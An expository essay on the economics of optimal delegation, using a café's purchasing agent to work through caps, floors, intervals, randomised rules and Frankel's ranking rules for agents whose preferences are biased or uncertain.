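# Simple limits on an AI agent whose preferences may change: ranking rules, budgets, quotas and what they cost

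## The delegation problem and what an unstable preference is

In economics, the delegation problem is how much freedom one party, the principal, should give another, the agent, to decide on its behalf. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The principal delegates because the agent sees facts that the principal does not, and sets limits because the agent wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström first defined the problem in his 1977 doctoral thesis, and economists have since applied it to import tariffs, regulated monopolies, investment budgets and school grades.

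A cap is a per-decision limit, which applies to each decision separately. Linked limits tie several decisions together. Under a budget, the agent chooses freely as long as its actions add up to a fixed total. Under a ranking rule, the agent only ranks the cases, and each case receives the action at its place on a list that the principal fixed in advance. Under a sequential quota, the agent meets the cases one at a time and gives each one of the remaining actions on such a list. Frankel (2014) showed in *Aligned Delegation* that each of these linked limits can be the best available to a principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences. His proof requires those preferences to stay the same from one decision to the next.

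### A purchasing agent

Suppose a café owner delegates her weekly stock order to a purchasing agent, either an employee or a piece of software. The agent tracks supplier prices, the contents of the storeroom and the week's bookings, which the owner doesn't have time to do. Depending on this information, the right order for her is between $500 and $1,500. The right order in a given week is the state, written θ. The agent always wants to order $200 more than that, perhaps because it gets blamed for empty shelves but not for spoiled milk. This gap is the bias, written λ.

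People accept such gaps all the time. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay and a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. Both are usually worth having anyway because they know much more than the client or patient.

The owner can't simply pay for good orders, because in the standard model she never learns the state and so can't tell afterwards which orders were good. She could still pay based on the order itself, for example with a bonus for small orders. Amador and Bagwell (2011), in *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps*, point out that the law can forbid this, as it may between a regulator and a regulated firm, and that social or ethical considerations discourage it elsewhere. In the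 2011 working paper behind his article, Frankel (2011) argues that even where payment is legal, the principal can't set a useful bonus without knowing how the agent trades money off against the decision. A righteous teacher would ignore the bonus and grade as she thought right, while an apathetic one would first secure the largest possible bonus and only then consider the students. A principal who wants a rule that works with both kinds of agent therefore gains nothing from offering money. If the purchasing agent is software, it is also unclear what the bonus would consist of.

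Wasteful procedures are a partial substitute. Amador and Bagwell let the principal attach them to some actions, which hurts both sides equally, and derive conditions under which the best rule doesn't use them.

The remaining option is to restrict the orders, which can help or hurt. Suppose the owner forbids any order above $1,200. In a week when the right order is $1,100, the agent would like to spend $1,300, and the cap brings it within $100 of what she wants. In a festival week, when the right order is $1,500, the cap leaves the café $300 short, which is a larger error than the $200 the agent would overspend without it. A looser cap would reduce the festival-week shortfall but restrain the agent less in an ordinary week. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) summarises Holmström's general finding on this trade-off, which is that the principal should grant the agent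 more discretion the closer their preferences are.

### Two benchmarks

On a scale where the smallest sensible order is 0 and the largest is 1, $1,000 is one unit and the agent's bias is λ = 0.2. The state θ is uniform on [0,1], so every value in the range is equally likely. If the agent takes action a, the principal's loss is (a − θ)². The agent's own loss is (a − θ − λ)², so it prefers a = θ + λ. Squaring makes a $400 mistake four times as bad as a $200 mistake, in either direction. A real café owner may well mind an empty fridge more than a full one, but the symmetric version is standard in this literature because it keeps the formulas short. The agent can order more than 1, although the owner never wants it to.

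With no delegation, the owner fixes the order in advance without the agent's information. Her best fixed order is the middle of the range, a = 1/2, or $1,000. Her expected loss is then the variance of θ:

∫₀¹ (1/2 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

With full discretion, the agent may take any action. It overshoots by λ in every state, so the loss is λ², or 0.04. This is as bad for the owner as a steady error of $200 a week, while the fixed order is as bad as a steady error of about $289 a week. She therefore does better to let the agent order freely.

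Since full information would bring the loss down to zero, any device can be placed on a scale between the two extremes. Its surplus share is the proportion of the way that it moves the principal from the payoff of no delegation (0%) to that of full information (100%). In this example the formula is

surplus share = 1 − 12 × (expected loss per decision).

Full discretion therefore has a surplus share of 1 − 12λ², which is 52% at λ = 0.2. The share falls quickly as the bias grows, and when the share is negative, the owner would have done better with her fixed order.

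| Bias λ | In the café | Expected loss under full discretion | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $100 | 0.01 | 88% |
| 0.2 | $200 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 0.289 | $289 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 0.4 | $400 | 0.16 | −92% |

At the break-even point, λ = 1/√12 ≈ 0.289, the agent's bias does as much harm as the owner's ignorance. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found a similar condition when the alternative to delegating is for the principal to ask the agent for advice and then decide herself. She does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

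With ten independent orders instead of one, the loss per order is still 1/12 or λ². The number of decisions matters only when a limit links them.

### Expected payoff or worst case

These calculations assumed that the owner knows how likely each state is and how large the bias is. If she doesn't, she can assign a probability to each possibility (a prior) and pick the limit with the best expected payoff. Or she can pick the limit with the highest payoff in the worst case, which doesn't require probabilities.

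Frankel takes the second route for the agent's preferences. He calls each possible utility function of the agent a type. In his setup, the principal announces the rules, and an imaginary devil then picks the type under which those rules work out worst for her. Rules that do best against this devil are max-min optimal. The devil does not choose the states, over which the principal has a prior.

Whether the owner should let the agent order freely can depend on whether she judges by expected loss or worst-case loss. Suppose she believes the bias is 0.1 with probability 95% and 0.6 with probability 5%. The expected loss from full discretion is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.0275, about a third of the loss from a fixed order, so she should let the agent order freely if she judges by expected loss. But the worst-case loss is 0.36, more than four times the loss from a fixed order, so she should not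 give the agent full discretion if she judges by the worst case.

The advantage of the prior is that it uses everything the owner believes, including her belief that the bad type is rare. Herrmann and colleagues use a prior in this way to reason about AI systems. They show that an owner willing to delegate any problem at all must believe the agent is almost perfectly aligned with her, but that for particular kinds of problem, an accurate but misaligned agent can still be worth using in expectation.

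The prior is hard to specify. A type in Frankel's model is a whole function from states and actions to payoffs, and he doubts that a principal could put sensible probabilities on a large set of such functions. Even with a prior, he adds, the standard tools for finding the best rules assume that the agent's private information is one number per period and that payments are possible. Rules that depend on an exact prior can also fail if the prior is slightly wrong. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes an auction in which two bidders' valuations are identical with probability one half. In theory, the seller can extract the full value of the object by forcing each bidder into a side bet that pays the bidder 1 if the two bids match and takes 1 from the bidder if they differ. The bet is fair only if the probability is exactly one half. If it is actually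 40%, each bidder expects to lose 0.2 on the bet and stays out of the auction. Carroll remarks that nobody would expect to see such an auction in practice.

A worst-case rule needs no such number. He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Delegation without Priors* that the principal does not have to expect the worst to use such a rule, which gives her a guarantee that holds whatever happens. In Frankel's setting, the guarantee comes from a property he calls aligned delegation. Under the right rules, every agent type considered possible acts as if it shared the principal's preferences, so it no longer matters which type she has.

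The guarantee then depends on which types she considers possible. A guarantee against every bias up to 0.2 does not cover an agent with a bias of 0.25. If she allows for biases of any size, one far-fetched type can determine the rules for all the others. If she also has only one decision to make, she is back to the fixed order, because, as Frankel notes, aligned delegation gives the agent no input in that case.

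It seems reasonable to use each criterion where it fits, as Frankel's mixture does. A café has years of receipts from which to estimate its needs, but nothing comparable about the motives of a new purchasing agent. Zhou (2025) divides the problem similarly, with a prior for how much of a resource an agent needs and a worst case for how the agent trades one resource off against another. The model of He and colleagues reverses this division, fixing the bias and taking the worst case over states. It describes a firm that knows its manager likes to build empires but has little experience of the market it is entering. At a bias of 0.4, full discretion loses 0.16 in every state, while the fixed order loses as much as 0.25 when the state is at either end of the range. A worst-case principal choosing between these two rules therefore picks full discretion, although the fixed order loses only half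 as much on average.

### Four things that go by the name of instability

An owner who complains that she "can't rely on" her purchasing agent's preferences might mean any of several things, which require different limits.

The principal may not know the agent's bias. It could be 0.2 or −0.3, but it is the same in every order. The agent's preferences are still stable in the sense that matters for the theory, because the same utility function applies to every decision, whether or not the principal knows that function.

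A preference can be stable in this sense even if the gap between the agent's ideal order and the right order varies. Suppose the agent's ideal order is 1.2θ + 0.1. It then overshoots by 0.1 in the quietest week and by 0.3 in the busiest, so the excess in the owner's records varies with the state θ even though the preference stays the same. Frankel allows for agents of this kind, under a stricter limit than a budget. To establish that a preference has changed, the owner would have to compare weeks in which the right order was the same.

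When such a comparison shows a difference, the bias varies between decisions, which is called preference drift. The agent might overshoot by 0.1 on dairy and by 0.3 on coffee at the same state, or change its habits after a software update. Under full discretion, the loss is easy to calculate because it depends only on the average of λ². A steady bias of 0.2 gives an average of 0.04 and a surplus share of 52%. A bias that is 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half has the same mean, but the average of λ² rises to 0.05 and the surplus share falls to 40%. Drift is a harder problem under linked limits, because they rely on the agent to weigh one decision against another.

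A third possibility is an agent that disagrees with its own later selves. Every Monday it wants to spend freely this week and economise from next week on. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. The pattern can be perfectly regular, and the principal may know it in full. Frankel cites two studies of this case, one by Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe on monetary policy and one by Amador, Werning and Angeletos on saving. In both, the principal and the agent agree about each period on its own and disagree only about how much weight to give the present against the future. Under the conditions given in these studies, the best rule sets a cutoff in each period and lets the agent do as it likes below it.

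Finally, the agent may just make mistakes, such as misreading an invoice or, if it is a language model, giving a different answer when asked the same question again. Random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, on top of a steady bias of 0.2, produces an expected loss of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The drifting agent above has the same expected loss, so the owner cannot tell the two apart from her average losses. To distinguish them, she could give the agent the same week's figures twenty times and average its orders. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but a taste for coffee would remain. The difference matters for the choice of limit because an agent with a taste for coffee will use whatever room a budget leaves to buy more coffee, while random errors don't consistently favor coffee.

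Frankel's model covers only the first of these cases, the bias that is fixed but unknown. The agent learns its utility function once, before it sees any state, and the same function applies to all N decisions. Some decisions can count for more than others, but the principal and the agent share the same weights, so they cannot disagree about how much present decisions matter relative to future ones. Agents can be uncertain about future states, but they make no mistakes when they choose. Whether AI agents fit this description is an empirical matter. Herrmann and colleagues, who also assume a consistent agent, concede that the assumption rarely holds in practice. They warn that systems built on neural networks may behave differently in different contexts, or may have circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No single utility function can represent circular preferences,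 so an agent that has them has no fixed type for the principal to be uncertain about.

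## Limits on a single decision: caps, floors and intervals

The café owner's simplest option is to set a maximum order. Suppose for now that she has one order to delegate and knows the agent's bias is 0.2.

### The best cap for a known bias

Under a cap c, the agent orders θ + λ if it can and c if it can't. The cap starts to bind at the state θ = c − λ. In quieter weeks the owner loses λ², as under full discretion, and in busier weeks she loses (c − θ)². Her expected loss is

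L(c) = (c − λ)λ² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ,

where the integral runs from c − λ to 1. Raising the cap slightly makes no difference in the weeks when it doesn't bind. In the other weeks it raises the order, which helps if the order was too small and hurts if it was already too large. Over the same range, the slope of the loss is

L′(c) = 2 ∫ (c − θ) dθ,

which is zero when c equals the average state among the weeks in which the cap binds. Those states run from c − λ to 1, so their average is (1 + c − λ)/2. Setting c equal to this average gives c = 1 − λ.

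At λ = 0.2 the best cap is 0.8, or $1,300. It binds whenever the right order is above $1,100, and the right order in those weeks averages $1,300. The cap is therefore the order the owner would place herself if she knew only that the right order was above $1,100.

Substituting c = 1 − λ into the loss gives λ² − (4/3)λ³, which is about 0.029 at λ = 0.2. The surplus share rises from 52% under full discretion to 65%. She doesn't have to get the cap exactly right, since the $1,200 cap from the earlier example still has a surplus share of 62%.

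| Bias λ | Best cap | Weeks in which the agent orders freely | Expected loss | Surplus share | Surplus share, full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1,400 | 80% | 0.009 | 90% | 88% |
| 0.2 | $1,300 | 60% | 0.029 | 65% | 52% |
| 0.3 | $1,200 | 40% | 0.054 | 35% | −8% |
| 0.4 | $1,100 | 20% | 0.075 | 10% | −92% |
| 0.5 | $1,000 | 0% | 0.083 | 0% | −200% |

A more biased agent hits a given cap even in quieter weeks. This lowers the average right order across the weeks when the cap binds, so the owner should lower the cap too. At λ = 1/2, the agent wants to order at least 1/2 even in the quietest week, so a cap of 1/2 binds every week and the agent's information no longer affects the order. With full discretion, the agent is worth using only up to a bias of 0.289. The cap raises that limit to 1/2, an increase of almost three quarters.

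Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, call this pattern the Ally Principle and note that Holmström proved it for intervals. It can fail for other sets of permitted actions, and it reverses in their model, where a proposer offers a menu to someone who can reject the whole menu. The proposer grants discretion to avoid a veto, so a more sympathetic veto player gets less discretion.

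An agent that under-orders by 0.2 needs a floor at 0.2, or $700, instead of a cap. If the owner doesn't know whether the agent over-orders or under-orders, she can use both limits and permit any order from $700 to $1,300. An agent with a bias of 0.2 in either direction only ever reaches the limit on that side. For any bias λ between −0.2 and 0.2, the expected loss is 0.6λ² + 0.0053, which is never more than 0.029. As the range of possible biases widens to ±0.5, the floor and the cap meet at $1,000, which is the same as the fixed order.

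For some disagreements, a simple limit helps only when the agent's bias runs in one direction. In Malladi (2021), *Delegated Costly Screening*, lawmakers let local officials decide how much menial work welfare applicants must do for a given payment. If the officials care more than the lawmakers about paying each applicant the right amount, a floor on payments leads them to choose exactly the scheme the lawmakers want. The lawmakers can set this floor knowing only the direction of the disagreement. If the officials care more than the lawmakers about sparing applicants the work, the floor has no effect. Any restriction that does help is complicated and backfires with some officials who have the same kind of bias to a different degree.

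### When an interval is the best rule

The owner could also forbid a range of orders below the cap. Suppose she keeps the $1,300 cap but forbids orders between $900 and $1,100. An agent that wanted $950 orders $900, which is closer to what she wants, while one that wanted $1,050 orders $1,100, which is further away. With uniform states the two effects cancel on average, but the orders are more spread out around the right ones, which raises the expected loss by about 0.0007. The gap would reduce her expected loss if weeks in which the agent wanted slightly less than $1,000 were much more common than weeks in which it wanted slightly more.

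Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, turned this comparison into a general test. They define the backward bias as

T(θ) = F(θ) × (the agent's ideal action at θ − the average of the principal's ideal actions over all states up to θ),

where F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. As *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their result, if T is strictly convex, the best set of permitted actions contains no decision, one decision or an interval of decisions. With a constant bias and a density f, the second derivative of T is f(θ) + λf′(θ). The test then requires that the density never fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/λ. At λ = 0.2, this allows an order to be up to 39% less likely than one $100 smaller. A uniform density doesn't fall at all, so it passes the test for any bias.

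Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk note in *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) that Alonso and Matouschek proved that their interval conditions are both necessary and sufficient when losses are quadratic, and that Amador and Bagwell did the same for a wider class of preferences. Kováč and Mylovanov (2009) found that, under a similar condition, the principal can't gain from lotteries over actions. So for the café with uniform states and a known bias of 0.2, no rule of any kind beats the $1,300 cap.

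*Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which an interval is not the best rule. To adapt it to the café, suppose the right order is $800 in an ordinary week and $1,400 in a festival week, and the two are equally likely. The agent wants to order $1,000 or $1,600 instead. If the owner permits only $800 and $1,400, the agent picks the nearer one, which is always the right order. The best cap, $1,400, still lets the agent overspend by $200 in ordinary weeks and has an expected loss of 0.02. Jia shows that permitting only two amounts can still be better when the right orders cluster around two values rather than equal them exactly. The density then falls too steeply after the first cluster to pass the test.

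*Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) shows that holes can also help if the agent responds too weakly to the state. For example, an agent that treats every week as close to average might have an ideal order of 0.4θ + 0.3, which is between $800 and $1,200. Caps and floors don't help because its orders are already too close to the middle. If the owner permits only $750 and $1,250, the agent chooses the larger order exactly when the week is busier than average, and the expected loss falls from 0.030 under full discretion to 0.021. With uniform states, T is convex as long as the agent responds more than half as strongly as the principal would, so an interval is the right limit for an agent that overreacts to busy weeks.

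### Limits on one's own later choices

People also set limits on themselves. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study someone who will divide an income between spending and saving. This person has reason to keep options open, because they expect to learn later how badly they need the money, but also to rule some out, because they expect to be tempted to overspend. The earlier self is the principal and the later self is the agent.

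The need for money, θ, multiplies the value of current spending. The earlier self wants to maximise θU(s) + W(k), where U(s) is the value of spending s and W(k) is the value of saving k. The later self maximises θU(s) + βW(k), with β below 1. Dividing this by β gives (θ/β)U(s) + W(k), so the later self behaves like an untempted person whose need is θ/β. At β = 0.8, it treats every need as 25% more urgent than it is. The earlier self cannot verify the need, so it can only choose which splits of the income between spending and saving to permit.

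A minimum-savings rule, which is a cap on spending, lets the later self choose freely up to some need θ* and then binds. The best θ* satisfies

θ*/β = the average of θ over all needs of at least θ*.

As in the café calculation, the limit is set so that the exaggerated need of the person who just reaches it equals the average true need of everyone who reaches it. If needs are uniform on [0,1] and β = 0.8, θ* is 2/3, so the later self chooses freely two thirds of the time. With logarithmic U and W, the later self must save at least 55% of the income.

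This threshold is the whole solution if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) increases with θ up to θ*. At β = 0.8, the condition holds as long as a need that is 1% greater is never more than 6% less likely. This is because, as with holes in the café's orders, removing some intermediate spending levels makes people with slightly smaller needs spend less, which the earlier self welcomes, but makes people with slightly greater needs spend more. The harm from the extra spending outweighs the benefit unless the smaller needs are much more common.

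Amador and colleagues also concluded that the best rule includes a minimum level of savings, whatever the distribution of needs. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of the earlier paper's results, showing that the best rule can involve deliberate waste when there are two possible levels of need, and that it can impose waste on the person with the greatest need even when needs vary continuously.

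The model also applies to a government that limits other people's choices for their own good, and Amador and colleagues mention minimum schooling laws as an example. Its threshold limits each decision separately, so it works best when the need in one period doesn't help predict the need in the next. Halac and Yared (2014) studied governments that overspend and face shocks that persist from year to year, and found that the best rule then depends on past shocks.

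### When the agent's second choice is unknown

The two-order menu for ordinary and festival weeks worked because the owner could predict what the agent would do when it couldn't have its first choice. In an ordinary week the agent wants $1,000, and $800 is closer to that than $1,400. But if it wants to avoid empty shelves strongly enough, it may prefer $1,400. The menu then loses 0.36 in ordinary weeks and nothing in festival weeks, or 0.18 on average. This is twice the loss from a fixed order of $1,100 and nine times the loss from the $1,400 cap. Under the cap, the owner doesn't need to know how strongly the agent wants to avoid empty shelves, because the agent can have its first choice in an ordinary week and takes the nearest permitted order in a festival week.

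Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025), in *Robust Delegation*, prove a general version of this point. Their principal knows the agent's ideal action in every state. She doesn't know how the agent ranks the alternatives, except that it likes actions less the further they are from the ideal in a given direction. She judges each set of permitted actions by the worst agent consistent with this knowledge. Permitting the actions that fall in a set's gaps never makes her worst case worse, so with a one-dimensional decision she can always use an interval. Knowing less about the agent also strengthens the case for intervals, because an interval that is best for some range of possible rankings remains best when she allows for more of them.

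This seems the better argument for simple limits on an unfamiliar agent, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution of states. But it assumes the principal knows what the agent would do if left alone. Alonso and colleagues assume only that the principal knows a range of possible ideal actions, and they find that a set of permitted actions without gaps is still among the best.

The result is less favourable to limits that tie several quantities together. Suppose the agent orders both coffee and dairy and must spend an exact total. If its favourite combination costs more or less than that total, the owner can't predict which of the permitted combinations it will choose instead. Alonso and colleagues show that such a limit is worse than no delegation in their setting. Frankel's case for budgets therefore depends on knowing more about how the agent trades off one decision against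 another. Limits on contested decisions can also distort decisions that both sides agree on. With quadratic losses and uniform states, full discretion is the single best rule when there are more than twelve agreed decisions for every contested one.

### When the likelihood of each state is unknown

Now suppose the owner knows the agent's preferences but has just opened in a new town and has no idea how busy the weeks will be. He and colleagues show that if she judges fixed rules by their loss in the worst state, she can't do better than full discretion for any bias up to 1/2. Any fixed rule that responds to the agent's information exposes her to the agent's full bias in some state, where she loses λ². The $1,300 cap still does no harm by this standard. At λ = 0.2 its largest loss is 0.04, the same as under full discretion, and it does no worse than full discretion in any state.

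The owner can sometimes guarantee a lower expected loss by choosing between rules at random. He and colleagues give an example with a bias of 1/2, where the best single rule guarantees a loss of at most 0.25. Suppose the owner fixes the order at 1/4 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything between 1/2 and 1. The fixed order does badly in busy weeks and the free choice in quiet ones, but her expected loss is at most 3/16, or about 0.19, in any state.

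McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, work out how far the principal can take this. With quadratic losses, both parties care only about the mean and variance of the action, so she can attach more variance to larger average orders. The agent will accept the extra risk for a larger order in a busy week but not in a quiet one. Like a wasteful procedure, the variance hurts both sides, so the principal uses it only where the better information outweighs the harm. If the bias is small in quiet weeks and grows as weeks get busier, the best rule may give the agent what it wants in the quietest weeks. It then assigns a different lottery to each busier state, until the busiest states, which all share one lottery. With a constant bias of 0.2, the individual lotteries begin at the lowest state and the shared lottery applies above θ = 0.8.

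In a paper that merges this work with a parallel project, he and his colleagues show how to produce the same results without asking the agent to report the state. The owner always permits one low default order and always forbids the orders just above it. Above this gap, she may also permit an interval with a randomly drawn floor and ceiling. At λ = 0.2 the default is $698 and the gap ends at $702. At λ = 0.5 the gap runs from $908 to $1,092. A lottery over intervals can't produce these results, because any interval that contains the default and a much larger order also contains the gap between them.

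Jia proves that if the owner knows the average right order, and that average exceeds the bias, no rule gives a better guarantee than a lottery over caps. At λ = 0.2 and an average of 0.5, the owner sets the cap at 1 half the time and otherwise draws one at random between 0.5 and 1. The owner tells the agent the cap before it orders.

| What the owner knows about the right order | Best rule at λ = 0.2 | Loss |
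|---|---|---|
| Range only, no lotteries | Full discretion, or a cap at 0.8 | 0.0400 (worst case) |
| Range only, lotteries allowed | Default, gap and random interval | 0.0393 (worst case) |
| Range and average | Random cap | 0.0367 (worst case) |
| Uniform distribution | Cap at 0.8 | 0.0293 (expected) |

These results show that intervals are not always best, but at a moderate bias they give the owner little reason to abandon the cap. The default-and-gap rule improves her guarantee by only 0.0007, and if the states turn out to be uniform, its expected loss is 0.0379, 0.0086 more than the cap's. She would also have to run a lottery and stick to the result, and Jia concedes that literal lotteries over legal caps are uncommon. At a bias of 0.5, however, the best lottery cuts the guaranteed loss by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. He and colleagues add that the same rule remains optimal if the principal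 knows only an upper limit on the bias, even if the bias varies with the state.

Uncertainty about the states also affects whether the owner should link decisions. McGovern and colleagues consider a principal who delegates several decisions at once and doesn't know how their states are distributed or correlated. If the preferences are the same in every decision, she can't improve her guarantee by linking them, so she may as well apply the one-decision rule to each separately. In the worst case, every week is equally busy, and she would learn nothing by asking the agent to rank them. Frankel's principal can benefit from a ranking because she has a prior over the states. The argument for separate rules also doesn't hold when the size of a constant bias differs between decisions, and McGovern and colleagues leave open whether linking would help in that case.

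## Ranking rules

Suppose the café owner now has ten branches, each needing an order this week. The right order for each branch is still anywhere between $500 and $1,500, and she can learn nothing about the others from a busy week at one branch. The purchasing agent sees the figures for all ten before it orders anything. The owner could apply the $1,300 cap to each branch separately. Under a ranking rule, she would instead list ten amounts, and the agent would rank the branches from quietest to busiest. The branch it ranks as quietest would get the smallest amount, and the one it ranks as busiest would get the largest.

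A school that grades on a strict curve uses this kind of rule. The top 10% of students get an A and the next 15% an A−, however generous the teacher feels. Similarly, the purchasing agent would like to spend $200 more at every branch, but total spending is the same however it ranks the branches.

### Why the agent ranks honestly

Take just two branches, with right orders of $700 and $1,300, and a list with the amounts $833 and $1,167. On the scale from 0 to 1, the states are 0.2 and 0.8 and the actions are 1/3 and 2/3. An agent with a bias of 0.2 has a total loss of 0.12 if it ranks the branches honestly and 0.52 if it reverses them. For an agent with no bias, the losses are 0.04 and 0.44. Lying costs both agents exactly 0.4. In general, when the smaller action a₁ and the larger action a₂ have to go to the states θ₁ < θ₂, an honest ranking saves an agent with quadratic losses

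2(a₂ − a₁)(θ₂ − θ₁).

The bias λ doesn't appear in this formula because it makes the agent want more for both branches, which the ranking can't provide.

The argument doesn't require quadratic losses. Write U(a|θ) for a party's payoff from action a in state θ. The payoff has increasing differences if, for any a₂ > a₁ and θ₂ > θ₁,

U(a₂|θ₂) − U(a₁|θ₂) ≥ U(a₂|θ₁) − U(a₁|θ₁).

In the café, this means that replacing a smaller order with a larger one is worth at least as much at a busy branch as at a quiet one. If an agent with such preferences has ranked a busier branch below a quieter one, swapping the two never lowers its payoff, because the change equals the left side of the inequality minus the right side. A series of such swaps turns any ranking into the honest one, so the honest ranking is at least as good for the agent as any other. The owner's preferences also have increasing differences,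 so she would choose the same ranking herself, and the rule produces aligned delegation.

Many kinds of agent meet this condition. The agent may over-order or under-order by any amount, overreact to busy weeks, or mind an empty fridge ten times as much as a full one. Even an agent that doesn't care which branch is busy meets it, with equality. Such an agent is indifferent between all rankings, and Frankel assumes that it then does what the principal prefers. This assumption matters. If the agent instead ranked the ten branches at random, the owner's surplus share would be −82%, because she would be giving the branches very different orders for no reason.

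### What a ranking is worth

With quadratic losses, the best amount for each place on the list is the average state of the branch that will occupy it. For N independent states drawn uniformly from [0,1], the j-th lowest averages j/(N+1). With ten branches, the amounts on the list run from $591 to $1,409 in steps of about $91.

The remaining loss comes from the variation of each state around that average. The variance of the j-th lowest state is

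j(N + 1 − j) / ((N + 1)²(N + 2)).

Since j(N + 1 − j) adds up to N(N + 1)(N + 2)/6 over all places on the list, the average loss per decision is 1/(6(N + 1)). The surplus share is then

1 − 12/(6(N + 1)) = (N − 1)/(N + 1).

This agrees with the figures in Frankel's working paper.

| Branches | List | Expected loss per order | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 2 | $833, $1,167 | 0.056 | 33% |
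| 3 | $750, $1,000, $1,250 | 0.042 | 50% |
| 5 | $667 to $1,333 | 0.028 | 67% |
| 10 | $591 to $1,409 | 0.015 | 82% |
| 20 | $548 to $1,452 | 0.008 | 90% |

With ten branches, the owner loses as much as if every order were off by $123. The typical error is $144 in the middle of the list and $83 at either end.

At a bias of 0.2, the best cap has a surplus share of 65%, and ranking does better with five or more branches. At a bias of 0.1, the cap's share is 90%, and ranking needs 19 branches to beat it. At 0.4, two branches are enough. These comparisons favour the cap because they assume the owner knows the bias and sets the cap accordingly. The ranking rule has the same surplus share whether the bias is 0.2, 2 or −2.

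The owner could also use a cruder ranking, asking only which five branches are busier and giving those $1,227 each and the others $773. This list just repeats two amounts, so the agent still has no reason to lie. The surplus share is 62%, close to that of the best cap.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

A ranking rule wastes some of what the agent knows. For example, the agent can't tell the owner that all ten branches are having a busy week. To allow for this, she could add a second list, with every amount $100 higher, and let the agent pick the list as well as the ranking. But an agent that always wants to spend as much as possible would pick the higher list every week. The owner would then have an ordinary ranking rule with every amount $100 too high, and her surplus share against this agent would fall from 82% to 70%.

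Frankel's main theorem extends this reasoning to every possible rule. It concerns what he calls probability assignment mechanisms, in which the principal fixes how many times each action occurs across the N decisions and the agent chooses which action to assign to each decision. The agent may also assign lotteries over actions, as long as the expected number of times each action occurs equals the number the principal fixed. A ranking rule is the special case in which each amount on the list occurs exactly once.

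The theorem has two conditions. First, every probability assignment mechanism must produce aligned delegation, which the swap argument shows is the case when both sides have increasing differences. Second, the set of agent types the principal considers possible must be rich, meaning it includes some types so extreme that they ignore the states when choosing how often each action occurs.

One such type has the payoff U(a|θ) − (a − L)²ⁿ, where L is a very large number. Expanding the second term gives a series of powers of a, each multiplied by a power of L. The largest of these powers of L multiplies a itself, so the agent first makes the sum of its actions as large as the rule allows. Among the ways of reaching that sum, it prefers the smallest sum of squares, then the largest sum of cubes, and so on. The states affect only U, which matters far less. With a larger n, the agent fixes more of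 these sums before it considers the states. On a bounded range of actions, the sums of all the powers together determine how often each action occurs. In the limit, the agent therefore uses each action as often in one week as in any other, and the states affect only which branch gets which action.

The proof takes an arbitrary rule, D, and compares it with probability assignment in three steps.

1. Because the set of types is rich, it contains a sequence of increasingly extreme types whose action frequencies under D approach some fixed frequencies μ, whatever the states are.
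2. Take one of these types and a particular set of states, and replace D with the probability assignment mechanism that has the frequencies this type chose under D. The agent can still do everything it did before, so it is at least as well off. Aligned delegation means that its choice is also the best one for the principal at those frequencies, so she is at least as well off too.
3. As the types become more extreme, the principal's payoff under D approaches a value no higher than her payoff from probability assignment with frequencies μ. That payoff is the same for every agent type, and the best probability assignment mechanism does at least as well. D therefore can't have a better worst case.

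The best mechanism of this class is a ranking rule. Suppose there are two branches and the fixed frequencies spread the orders evenly over the whole range. The agent would assign the quieter branch a random order from the lower half and the busier branch one from the upper half. The owner's expected loss would be 1/12, the same as if she ignored the agent. If she replaces each lottery with a single amount, 1/3 for the quieter branch and 2/3 for the busier one, the loss falls to 1/18. She can improve on any lottery this way, because each place in the ranking has one amount that is best on average. Frankel's result holds for any number of decisions and any joint distribution of the states.

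This argument is more convincing if the owner has reason to worry about such extreme agents. Frankel admits that he didn't choose the condition for the economic meaning of these particular types, but they belong to larger sets that he does consider meaningful, such as all preferences with increasing differences, or all those that are also concave in the action. An owner who can't rule out any preference in such a set has to allow for the extreme ones too. An owner who knows more can give the agent more freedom. For example, if she knows that the bias is the same for every order, a budget gives her a better guarantee. Richness is needed only for the claim that no other rule is better. The agent ranks honestly even without it, so an owner who uses a ranking rule with a milder agent still gets the surplus share in the table, though she may miss a possible gain.

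### Ranking as advice

The owner might not want to bind herself to a list. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) studies an expert who only gives advice, after which the decision-maker does whatever she thinks best. It shows that honest ranking is an equilibrium if the states are symmetrically distributed and both sides' payoffs have increasing differences. If the owner hears an honest ranking of her ten branches, she would choose the amounts on the list even if she were not bound to it.

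Advice about each branch separately is much less useful than a ranking. With a bias of 0.2, the agent can credibly tell the owner only whether a single branch's right order is below $600, which gives her a surplus share of 27%. If the bias is above 0.25, she can't believe anything it tells her about a single branch. A ranking of just two branches gives her 33% at any bias.

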